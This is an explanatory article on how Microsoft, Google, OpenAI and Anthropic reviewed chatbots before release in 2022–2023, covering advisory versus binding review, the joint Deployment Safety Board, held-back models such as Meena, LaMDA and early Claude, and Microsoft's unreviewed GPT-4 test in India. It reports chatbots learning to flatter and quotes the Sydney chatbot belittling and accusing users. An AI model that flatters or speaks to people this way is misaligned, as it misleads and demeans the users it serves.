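# Chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023 that went ahead over internal reviewers' objections

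## How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI reviewed AI products before release

The start-up OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Google opened its own, Bard, to some users in March. All three companies had ways of checking such products for dangers before release. In several launches, according to press reports and court testimony, reviewers had objected, had not finished their work, or had not heard about the launch.

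Much of the evidence comes from current and former employees who spoke to journalists and were not named. The companies have responded through named executives and spokespeople. There is also sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, which he co-founded. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Unlike unnamed sources, witnesses at the trial risk prosecution for perjury if they lie, though they can still misremember.

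### Why chatbots state falsehoods

These chatbots run on large language models, programs that developers train on enormous volumes of text, much of it from the internet, to predict how a piece of writing will continue. A model answers a question a small piece at a time, producing text that resembles what it learned from. This basic procedure does not check the answer against the facts, so a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), people tend to prefer agreeable responses, so models often learn to flatter and are sometimes less honest as a result.

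Testing is also difficult because the same question can draw a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. Microsoft's testers therefore make multiple attempts within a single exercise, according to the company's statement on its safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). Some of the company's measurements are also narrower than a layman might assume. Its "groundedness" score measures whether an answer matches the source text supplied to the model, so a correct answer that the source does not support counts as ungrounded. Reviewers can only estimate from a sample how often and how badly a chatbot will fail, and an executive can look at the same sample and find the risk acceptable.

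### Advisory and binding review

In a release review, a company checks an AI product's risks before the product reaches users. Executives may reject the findings of an advisory review, but if the review is binding, they can't release the product without the reviewers' approval. A compulsory review can still be advisory, since a company can require every team to submit its product but let executives disregard the findings.

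OpenAI's founders discussed something close to a binding review before the company existed. In an October 2015 email exchange, Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Musk that the two of them start a Safety Board and perhaps add three members over the following year. The board would act as a "second key" for releases, according to The Verge's summary of the exchange, which was an exhibit at the trial. The plan that OpenAI published in December 2023, after the launches discussed here, gave its reviewers a weaker, advisory role. ETV Bharat reported that a Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to the company's leadership and board of directors. Leadership would make the decisions, and the directors could reverse them.

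It can also be unclear when a product counts as released. In a limited test, a company tries an unreleased feature on a small share of real users, who may not know about it. In a staged release, it opens a product to a few users first and widens access as it finds and fixes faults. Microsoft counts its gradual release of the Bing chatbot among the steps it took to manage risk. The argument has some force, since large numbers of users find faults that testers miss. But both practices expose real people to a product whose faults the company is still finding, and a rule that requires review "before release" does little unless it also defines whether giving the first thousand users access counts as release.

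### Google

Google's Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, assessed products against the company's AI Principles, its published commitments on the use of the technology. The Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of senior research and safety executives, considered sensitive AI projects. A New York Times investigation of April 2023, which also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, called the council "powerful" but did not say whether it could stop a product on its own.

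Many products did not have to go to Gennai's group. In *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal, two employees said that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions they named were research papers and Google Cloud's own reviews of its customer deals and product releases. AI research in delicate areas such as biometrics, identity features or children also had to pass a "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team. Two unnamed employees are weak evidence for a claim about a company of Google's size, but Google's spokesman did not contradict them when he replied in the article that responsible AI remained a top priority.

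Google also scored products for their readiness in several categories. According to Bloomberg, products had to score 100 percent on child safety, but requirements in other categories were flexible. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that products might launch with a lower score on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias.

Google vetoed some of its own researchers' papers. In 2020 it blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models, and in January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi publish a critical one, according to the Times report in Communications Today. The review of Bard, however, was only advisory by Gennai's account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, her reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, and she told Bloomberg that a group of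 senior leaders in product, research and business made that decision.

### Microsoft

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, set the rules for AI products, while the Ethics and Society team trained product leaders and advised them on responsible design. Microsoft moved most of the Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Five current and former employees told the Times that product groups did not consistently follow the Office's guidelines and that the company did not consistently enforce them. Crampton responded that six years of work on AI and ethics had let Microsoft "move nimbly and thoughtfully". It is unclear from either account whether her office could have blocked a launch in 2022.

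According to a 2023 Microsoft statement, a Responsible AI Council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, took up difficult questions. The overall arrangement was partly meant to "convene leadership to make tough calls". This appears to describe an advisory system in which specialists bring problems to executives, who resolve them. Microsoft had also had an AI Red Team since 2018, which attacks AI systems to find their failures. In October 2023, however, the company was still "implementing processes" to make sure that the team consistently examined every high-risk generative product. By Microsoft's account, Bing's chatbot went through numerous rounds of such testing before its limited preview.

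### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI built the models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft put them into products, so a review by either company alone would have covered only part of the work. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review the most capable models before release.

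In its statement, Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 and describes how a review works. The two companies have defined capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in another product. Teams prepare documents for the board that record how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The review also covers what Microsoft calls capability discovery, which means finding out what the model can do. Microsoft then runs its own safety review of the finished product, where it can add filters and other safeguards and measure whether they work.

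That passage gives no figure for any threshold, names no board members, and includes no voting rule. It also doesn't mention whether a contract obliged either company to wait for the board's approval. It doesn't address limited tests either, which matters because one of the main complaints about the DSB concerns Microsoft's test of a new Bing on users in India in 2022.

Microsoft's accounts also leave it unclear when the board began. In October 2023 Microsoft wrote that it had used the DSB process on GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing. In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. Both can be true if the companies renamed or rebuilt an earlier body and kept its procedures, but Microsoft didn't mention an earlier body in its 2023 statement.

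There are only hints about how much power the board had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, complained to the Times that Microsoft had run the India test without the board's approval, and Shaw replied that the first real release had been approved. Both men seemed to assume that a release should have approval. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays the testimony from other press coverage. People do not usually seek a lawyer's clearance to skip an optional step, so it seems likely that review by the DSB was compulsory for some models. It is much less clear whether a refusal would have stopped a release. Kokotajlo's impression was that OpenAI's safety protocols,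 including the board, rarely slowed anything down.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for faults, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. Such testers report their findings but do not decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but that power was of little use in stopping a launch they had not heard about. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" over ChatGPT's release without any communication to the board, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

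### Overruled, skipped or misinformed

Journalists tend to describe these launches as cases of a company ignoring its safety staff. That description can cover at least three different situations, each of which requires different evidence to establish.

Two people familiar with Bard's review told the Times that two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the launch, but Google went ahead. If the review was advisory, nobody broke a rule, though it is still open to debate whether the executives judged well and whether they saw the objection as the reviewers wrote it. The Times also reported that Microsoft's ethicists and other employees wrote warnings in 2022, but it described no formal recommendation against release at Microsoft. The company did not take those employees' advice, which is a weaker example of overriding objections than overruling a completed review.

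A skipped review leaves no findings to reject, so the evidence must show that a rule required the review and that the launch or test went ahead without it. Kokotajlo alleged, from second-hand information, that this happened with a test in India. Microsoft denied in 2024 that the test used any OpenAI model, but testimony in 2026 contradicts the denial. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test afterwards and did nothing to stop the wider rollout, which could look like consent.

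In some cases, the people who could have intervened have a false picture of what the review covered. Murati described this in her testimony. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 also complained that he had given them inaccurate information about the "small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, as quoted in the online essay *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). The evidence in such cases is often one person's account of a conversation. The damage is the same whether the review was advisory or binding, because an official who believes that a model is exempt from review has no reason to hold it back.

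### Timeline, May 2022 to November 2023

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Microsoft ethicists and other employees warn in writing about the technology behind a planned chatbot | Staff and internal documents, in Communications Today |
| Summer 2022 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decides that the technology is ready and pushes every product team to adopt AI | Communications Today |
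| October 2022 | Microsoft moves most of the Ethics and Society team to other groups | Four unnamed people, in Communications Today |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests a new version of Bing in India | Kokotajlo, in the NZ Herald; Microsoft disputed which model it used |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public |
| December 2022 | Google's leaders declare a "code red", an emergency response to ChatGPT | Unnamed employees, in Insurance Journal |
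| February 2023 | Microsoft unveils the Bing chatbot | Public |
| Mid-March 2023 | Microsoft lays off the remaining Ethics and Society staff | Communications Today, crediting the newsletter Platformer |
| March 2023 | Two Google reviewers recommend against releasing Bard | Two unnamed people, in Communications Today |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to some users | Public |
| 26 October 2023 | Microsoft describes the DSB in its statement for the AI Safety Summit | Microsoft |
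| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns on 22 November | Public; dates in *OpenAI 2024-2025* |

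## Chatbots held back before ChatGPT: Meena, LaMDA and Claude

Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had one a few months before ChatGPT's release. Both companies kept their chatbots from the general public, so their decisions are a useful comparison for the launches that went ahead. They also help test a common argument for releasing quickly, that if one company blocks a product, another will release it anyway.

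### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project around 2018, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google announced the chatbot as Meena in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developers trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

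In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues had crowd workers chat with Meena and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense in reply to most questions but is rarely specific, so a chatbot could not score well by being evasive. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Meena scored 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for people and about 56 percent for the best of the other chatbots compared.

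A high score did not make Meena safe to release. The workers were supposed to mark down factual errors but had only common sense to go on, and the researchers never gave them a reason to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful. When Google announced Meena, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that there would be no external research demo for now because of the challenges of safety and bias, but that Google might make the trained model available to researchers in the coming months.

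Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, an earlier language model that it first gave only to researchers because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Three unnamed people also told the New York Times, in the article carried by Communications Today, that Google considered Meena too risky to release. The safety explanation is fairly well supported, since a named former manager and Google's own announcement both support it. Google's spokesman was vaguer, telling the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

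### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, and made it much larger. Google presented it at its annual conference in May 2021. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, played two recorded conversations, one with LaMDA answering as the dwarf planet Pluto and the other as a paper airplane. Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, warned that such models could reproduce bias, hateful speech and misleading information from their training text.

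The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. It generated several possible replies to each message. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, removed replies it rated unsafe, and the system ranked the rest by quality. LaMDA could also use a search system, a calculator and a translator to check its claims.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found that making the model bigger improved the quality of conversation but did much less for safety or for groundedness, which they defined as the share of its factual claims that authoritative sources supported. Further training on human ratings improved all three measures, but LaMDA remained below human level on safety and groundedness. De Freitas and Shazeer, who were pressing for a release, co-wrote the paper and so had helped produce evidence against one. The paper sets no minimum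 score for a public release, so people who accepted all its results could still have disagreed about whether to launch.

De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant and offer a public demo, according to people who spoke to the Journal. More than 500 million people used Assistant every month, so adding the chatbot to it would have been a far bigger step than a research demo. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives did not approve a public demo. At least once, they told the two researchers that the program fell short of company standards for safety and fairness.

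Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe the chatbot was sentient. He told the Journal that the company dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy internally. Google dismissed him that year for violating its employment and data-security policies and said his concerns had no merit. Lemoine, who had a stake in the story, was the only source the Journal cited for the claim that Google considered the release and then dropped it.

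### The AI Test Kitchen

At the same conference Google previewed a much narrower form of access, an app called AI Test Kitchen. People had to request a place, and the company began admitting small groups of American users on 25 August 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Google extended access to New Zealand in October.

The app offered three demos. Users could name a place and explore it in an imagined scene, give a goal and get a list of smaller tasks, or talk with LaMDA about dogs, a topic it was supposed to keep to even when the user tried to change the subject. Before opening the app, Google had experts attack the model to find its faults. They found that it could stereotype people by gender or cultural background and had trouble telling harmless uses of a sensitive term from hostile ones. Google (2022) added filters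 for sexual, hateful, violent and dangerous content, and wrote that its protections had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

Google staged the release and tightly limited both how many people could use LaMDA and what they could do with it. Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI models, told The Verge, in comments that Quartz repeated, that outsiders could get only a "skewed understanding" of a system when its maker decided which prompts to allow. The criticism is fair, since a person who can talk only about dogs will not discover what LaMDA says about medicine. But Google could hardly have removed the limits without losing most of the protection they gave.

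### Safety, reputation and the search business

Google's motives for caution are hard to separate, because a false or abusive answer can hurt the person who reads it and embarrass the company that published it. Its executives talked about both. At a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) reported that he also complained that the models invent things, and joked that one might name elephants as the animals that lay the largest eggs. Gizmodo summarised the executives' worry as being that a chatbot's errors could make people distrust Google's other products.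 All three outlets were relaying a single CNBC report, so they count as one source on the meeting.

Google also hesitated because of its search business. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared a public demo could hurt search advertising, the source of most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet. People who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to look through a page of links and advertisements. They are also less likely to visit the websites whose text the chatbot draws on, and Google did not want to anger the owners of those sites.

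Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before he co-founded the start-up Inflection AI, wanted to launch LaMDA. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he estimates that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine search. He was speaking years later and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, which competes with Google, so his account is better evidence that the argument took place than of how many people were on each side.

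Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that concern for its reputation was a major reason it had held LaMDA back. ChatGPT's success showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, though it did not make LaMDA any more accurate. Within weeks Google was hurrying to release its own chatbot. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for release and that, given the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, so the product was not quite the one that executives had turned down. Still, if they had refused only because of the harm to users, a competitor's launch should not have changed their minds so fast.

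Google's leaders have since disagreed about whether the company waited too long. Pichai defended the delay at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in October 2025, saying that the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. He thought the company would probably have launched a few months later anyway. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at Stanford University that December that Google had invested too little in the technology and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say foolish things. Both men described how a flawed chatbot would have looked coming from Google, which fits the reputational explanation better than the safety one.

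In every account, executives turned Meena and LaMDA down, and no account describes reviewers who wanted to block a release that the executives favoured. The refusals therefore don't show that Google's reviewers could stop a launch, because advisory and binding reviews produce the same result when reviewers and executives agree.

### Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer grew frustrated and prepared to leave. According to the Journal's sources, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. Its service, Character.AI, opened to the public in 2022 and lets people create and talk to chatbots that play famous figures or invented characters. Shazeer later said in a video interview that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

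Their departure is good evidence that blocking a product only moves it elsewhere. Within about a year of leaving, the two researchers had released similar technology to the public through a company without Google's review staff or its fear of embarrassment. Google's spokesman told the Journal that the company had to be more thoughtful than smaller start-ups about releasing AI. If that is right, Google's caution helped move the work to a less cautious company.

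By the time Bard launched, Google's Responsible Innovation group had recorded a concern that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that her 14-year-old son had formed such an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot before he killed himself. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas. Because the cases settled, no trial court decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries.

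The argument is weaker as a case against holding products back. Character.AI started with no users, whereas its founders had wanted to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which hundreds of millions of people already had on their phones and speakers. A similar fault there could have affected many more people, including children. Google's refusal also did not oblige anyone to release a role-playing chatbot with weak protections for teenagers. Google then licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders in August 2024, so the separation did not last.

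### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that the team was in awe of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decided to keep testing it internally because he feared a release would set off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

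Amodei gave the same explanation in a February 2026 podcast interview, which Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) also covered. According to NDTV, he said the decision was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but he thought "the world gained a few months". He had been less sure in 2024, when he told TIME he suspected it was the right thing to do but it was "not totally clear-cut".

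The best-known outside analysis of the delay is "Decoding Intentions", a paper published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it while Toner was on OpenAI's board, and it later became a point of contention between her and Altman. "Decoding Intentions" examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Its answer is the costly signal, a statement or action that will harm the sender if it fails to keep its word. A company that gives up money for safety, for example, is easier to believe than one that only says it cares about safety.

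In their view, Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by holding Claude back until a competitor had released something similar and by forgoing possible revenue. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have prompted elsewhere. They classed the delay as an installment cost, which the sender of a signal incurs over time and cannot recover.

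That classification is open to doubt, because Anthropic seems to have recovered part of the cost. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety took the delay as proof that the company put safety above money. By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, was describing the company's bet as "a safer technology makes more money". The paper has a separate category, reducible costs, for those the sender incurs up front and can later offset, and the delay arguably belongs there. The delay may also have been a weak signal in 2022, when few people outside Anthropic would have known it had a finished chatbot to withhold.

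Anthropic may have waited for ordinary commercial or technical reasons. A public chatbot needs a lot of computing power, as well as staff to run it and deal with abuse, and a company of 50 people may not have had enough of either. The dates give some support to this explanation. If fear of starting a race had been the only obstacle, Anthropic could have released Claude as soon as ChatGPT came out, but it took more than three months longer. Unfinished safety testing would explain that delay equally well. The public explanation comes almost entirely from Amodei, whose company benefits from it, and no internal document from 2022 has emerged to confirm or contradict him.

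The delay's effect is also uncertain. Some observers have speculated, without offering proof, that OpenAI employees heard about Claude and so rushed to release ChatGPT. Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do. Anthropic could control only its own releases, and it held Claude back until a competitor launched.

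## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in Bing in India, late 2022

In late 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had not reviewed the test. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 but later admitted it, so the main facts are better established than in episodes known only from unnamed employees. It is still unclear when the test began, how many users it included and what answers they received.

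### Complaints on Microsoft's support forum

On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. The user wrote that it had become rude after being compared unfavourably with Sophia, a humanoid robot. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and called the user "alone and powerless" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Fortune).

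Sydney also insisted that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive, although Musk had bought the company in October, and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* dates that exchange to 5 December. When the user cited a tweet by Musk about the purchase, Sydney called it a hoax, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. A second user, who claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted a reply in which Sydney called him mistaken, stubborn and gullible.

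These people gave first-hand accounts of their conversations, but they could not have known which model was writing the replies. Microsoft's customer service representative did not seem to know what they were talking about. Semafor reported that she asked whether the first post was about Bing.

The press did not report on the thread until February 2023, after Microsoft had launched Bing's chatbot and users were publishing similarly hostile replies from it. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, found the complaints and concluded that Microsoft had tried Sydney in both India and Indonesia. Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could authenticate the transcripts. Still, the early posts are probably genuine, because a hoaxer writing in November could hardly have guessed how Bing's chatbot would sound in February.

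Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, had just tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis had overlooked some complaints. A company spokesperson told reporters that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. The spokesperson said the lessons from that testing had helped with the new Bing. Press reports at this stage covered the chatbot's bad behavior and did not mention a missed safety review.

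### Microsoft's denial and reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, made that allegation in an interview the New York Times published on 4 June 2024. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Others had told him that Microsoft did this without the DSB's approval. He said the DSB learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

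Kokotajlo was repeating what he had heard, and the article does not identify his source. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and was prepared to forfeit shares worth roughly $1.7 million as a result. That is a reason to think he was sincere, but he could still have been misinformed.

Frank Shaw, Microsoft's spokesman, told the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald ran this first version of the article, which included the denial without correction. On the day of publication, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the India test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted Microsoft's denial. It said that readers who wanted dramatic revelations would be disappointed, which was a fair reading of the evidence that day.

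Shaw then corrected himself in a second statement, saying that Microsoft had looked further and discovered "a small flight" (a limited test) in Bing that included some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand but that they received approval later. The Times added this to its article, and a blogger, JL (2024), reposted the updated text that June.

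In June 2024, Microsoft confirmed the test, which it had previously denied. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) puts the confirmation nearly two years too late, after the New Yorker's investigation of April 2026. It may have confused the New Yorker article with the Times article, since the updated Times text says that Microsoft reversed itself "after this article was published". *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* also connects the reversal to Kokotajlo. It says that Microsoft first denied the secret testing and then changed its position following a former OpenAI employee's report.

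Kokotajlo's allegations were hearsay until Microsoft, which had the most reason to deny them, reversed itself and confirmed some of them. The Times wrote that Microsoft had confirmed the allegations, but Shaw's second statement confirmed only that the test used GPT-4 and that the DSB had not reviewed it. He did not say how the DSB found out about the test, or whether any of its members had considered stopping the wider launch.

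It is also unclear why Microsoft issued a false denial. Shaw may have answered before anyone had checked properly, or the company may not have been able to tell easily from its records which model had answered its users 18 months earlier. The second possibility is more troubling for a safety review, because reviewers who cannot tell which model produced a bad answer will struggle to find out what went wrong.

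### Whether the forum users met GPT-4

Microsoft's admission makes it more likely that the people on the forum were talking to GPT-4, but doesn't prove it. The place and approximate time match. Kokotajlo's description of strange behaviour toward users also fits the complaints, and the replies resemble those of the chatbot Microsoft launched in February 2023, which ran on GPT-4.

Parakhin's defence unintentionally adds some support. If Sydney had run for a year without complaints of this kind, something probably changed around November 2022, and a new model would be an obvious candidate. This is only modest evidence, because Parakhin's team missed complaints and could have missed older ones too.

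Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" leaves open whether GPT-4 was involved, though it sounds like a denial. The company was describing a feature it began testing in 2020, and it could have changed the underlying model several times in two years. An early version of GPT-4 would also have been earlier than the one in the February preview. More than a year later, Microsoft's spokesman was still wrong about which models the company had tested in India.

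There are also reasons for doubt. Shaw called the test small and said it mixed in results from the new model, so many people using Sydney in India must have received answers from something else. He referred to "results" in Bing, which may not mean chat replies. Microsoft could have given an older model the same name and similar instructions, which would make it sound like the later chatbot. If Schmidt was right about Indonesia, some complaints may have come from a country that Microsoft's admission did not cover.

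Sydney's mistake about Twitter does not help identify the model. Any model that had finished training before Musk bought the company could have made it, whether GPT-4 or an older one.

In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi treats the GPT-4 test and Sydney as the same thing, but this is his interpretation of Keach Hagey's later reporting, and he offers no separate evidence. GPT-4 probably wrote at least some of the replies in the thread, but this can't be confirmed unless Microsoft releases records of which model answered which user.

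### The test and ChatGPT

The first complaint was posted a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If the user had been talking to GPT-4, Microsoft cannot have started its test in response to ChatGPT's success. The common explanation for these launches, that ChatGPT's success frightened companies into abandoning their caution, would then not apply to the earliest case.

Microsoft could still have been acting under competitive pressure. Google dominated search, and according to the Times, Satya Nadella had been pressing Microsoft's product teams to adopt AI since the summer. The company had a commercial reason to try GPT-4 in Bing whatever OpenAI did with its own chatbot. ChatGPT's success may help explain the speed of the public launch in February, which was a separate decision from the test.

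It is also plausible that the engineers skipped review without intending to evade it. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India for about two years, so adding a better model for a small share of users could have seemed to them like an update to an existing experiment. They might not have thought of the rule requiring review before a "release", or might have thought it did not apply. This is a guess, since no one from the Bing team has explained the decision publicly, but it fits Microsoft's later difficulty in working out what it had tested.

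If the November complaint concerned an older model, the argument about motive is weaker but still has some force. An OpenAI employee knew about the GPT-4 test by the time of a directors' meeting in December, so if Microsoft decided on the test after ChatGPT's release, it had at most a month to decide, prepare the test and start it. A search company that constantly runs experiments could do that, but an earlier decision seems at least as likely.

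### How OpenAI's directors found out

The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a 2025 excerpt from her book about OpenAI, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described how the directors learned of the test. As summarised in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), the directors met for six hours without Altman or his co-founder Greg Brockman mentioning the test, and one independent director heard about it only in a hallway conversation afterwards. An employee told the director, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

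In April 2026 the New Yorker named the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and placed the meeting in December 2022. As McCauley was leaving, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The magazine described the product as an early version of ChatGPT, less precisely than Microsoft, which called it an early GPT-4 in Bing. The New Yorker also quoted Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the required review was "kind of completely ignored".

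The two accounts agree, but they may not be independent. Hagey's excerpt drew on insiders, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and the New Yorker's investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Few people could have described that meeting, so Hagey and the New Yorker's reporters may have relied on the same ones. Hilton's remark is on the record, which makes it more useful than an anonymous quotation, but the article does not explain how he knew.

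The reporting does not establish when Altman learned of the test. Zvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run it, but the reporting shows only that he did not mention it at the meeting. If he knew by then, he withheld a safety lapse from the people meant to oversee him during hours of briefing. If he did not know, he was not withholding the news, but OpenAI's chief executive was unaware that Microsoft, its main partner, had given the public access to OpenAI's most advanced model, even though at least one of his employees was calling the test a breach. That would be just as bad for the company's oversight.

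In a recorded deposition that the jury heard in May 2026, McCauley spoke about the wider problem, saying the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Neither court report quotes her on the conversation after the December meeting, so the evidence for that detail still comes from journalism rather than reported testimony.

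According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial, McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety board review of GPT-4 Turbo before it launched in India. The report appears to merge Microsoft's 2022 test of an early GPT-4 in India with a 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

In OpenAI's published reply to Kokotajlo in 2024, its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The Times printed no response from her about India. Warren and Trahan cited the test as an example of OpenAI's leadership putting profits before safety, although Microsoft ran it and no source shows that OpenAI's leaders agreed to it. The evidence for that charge is stronger on what OpenAI's executives failed to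 tell their directors than on the decision to run the test.

### Whether the DSB objected

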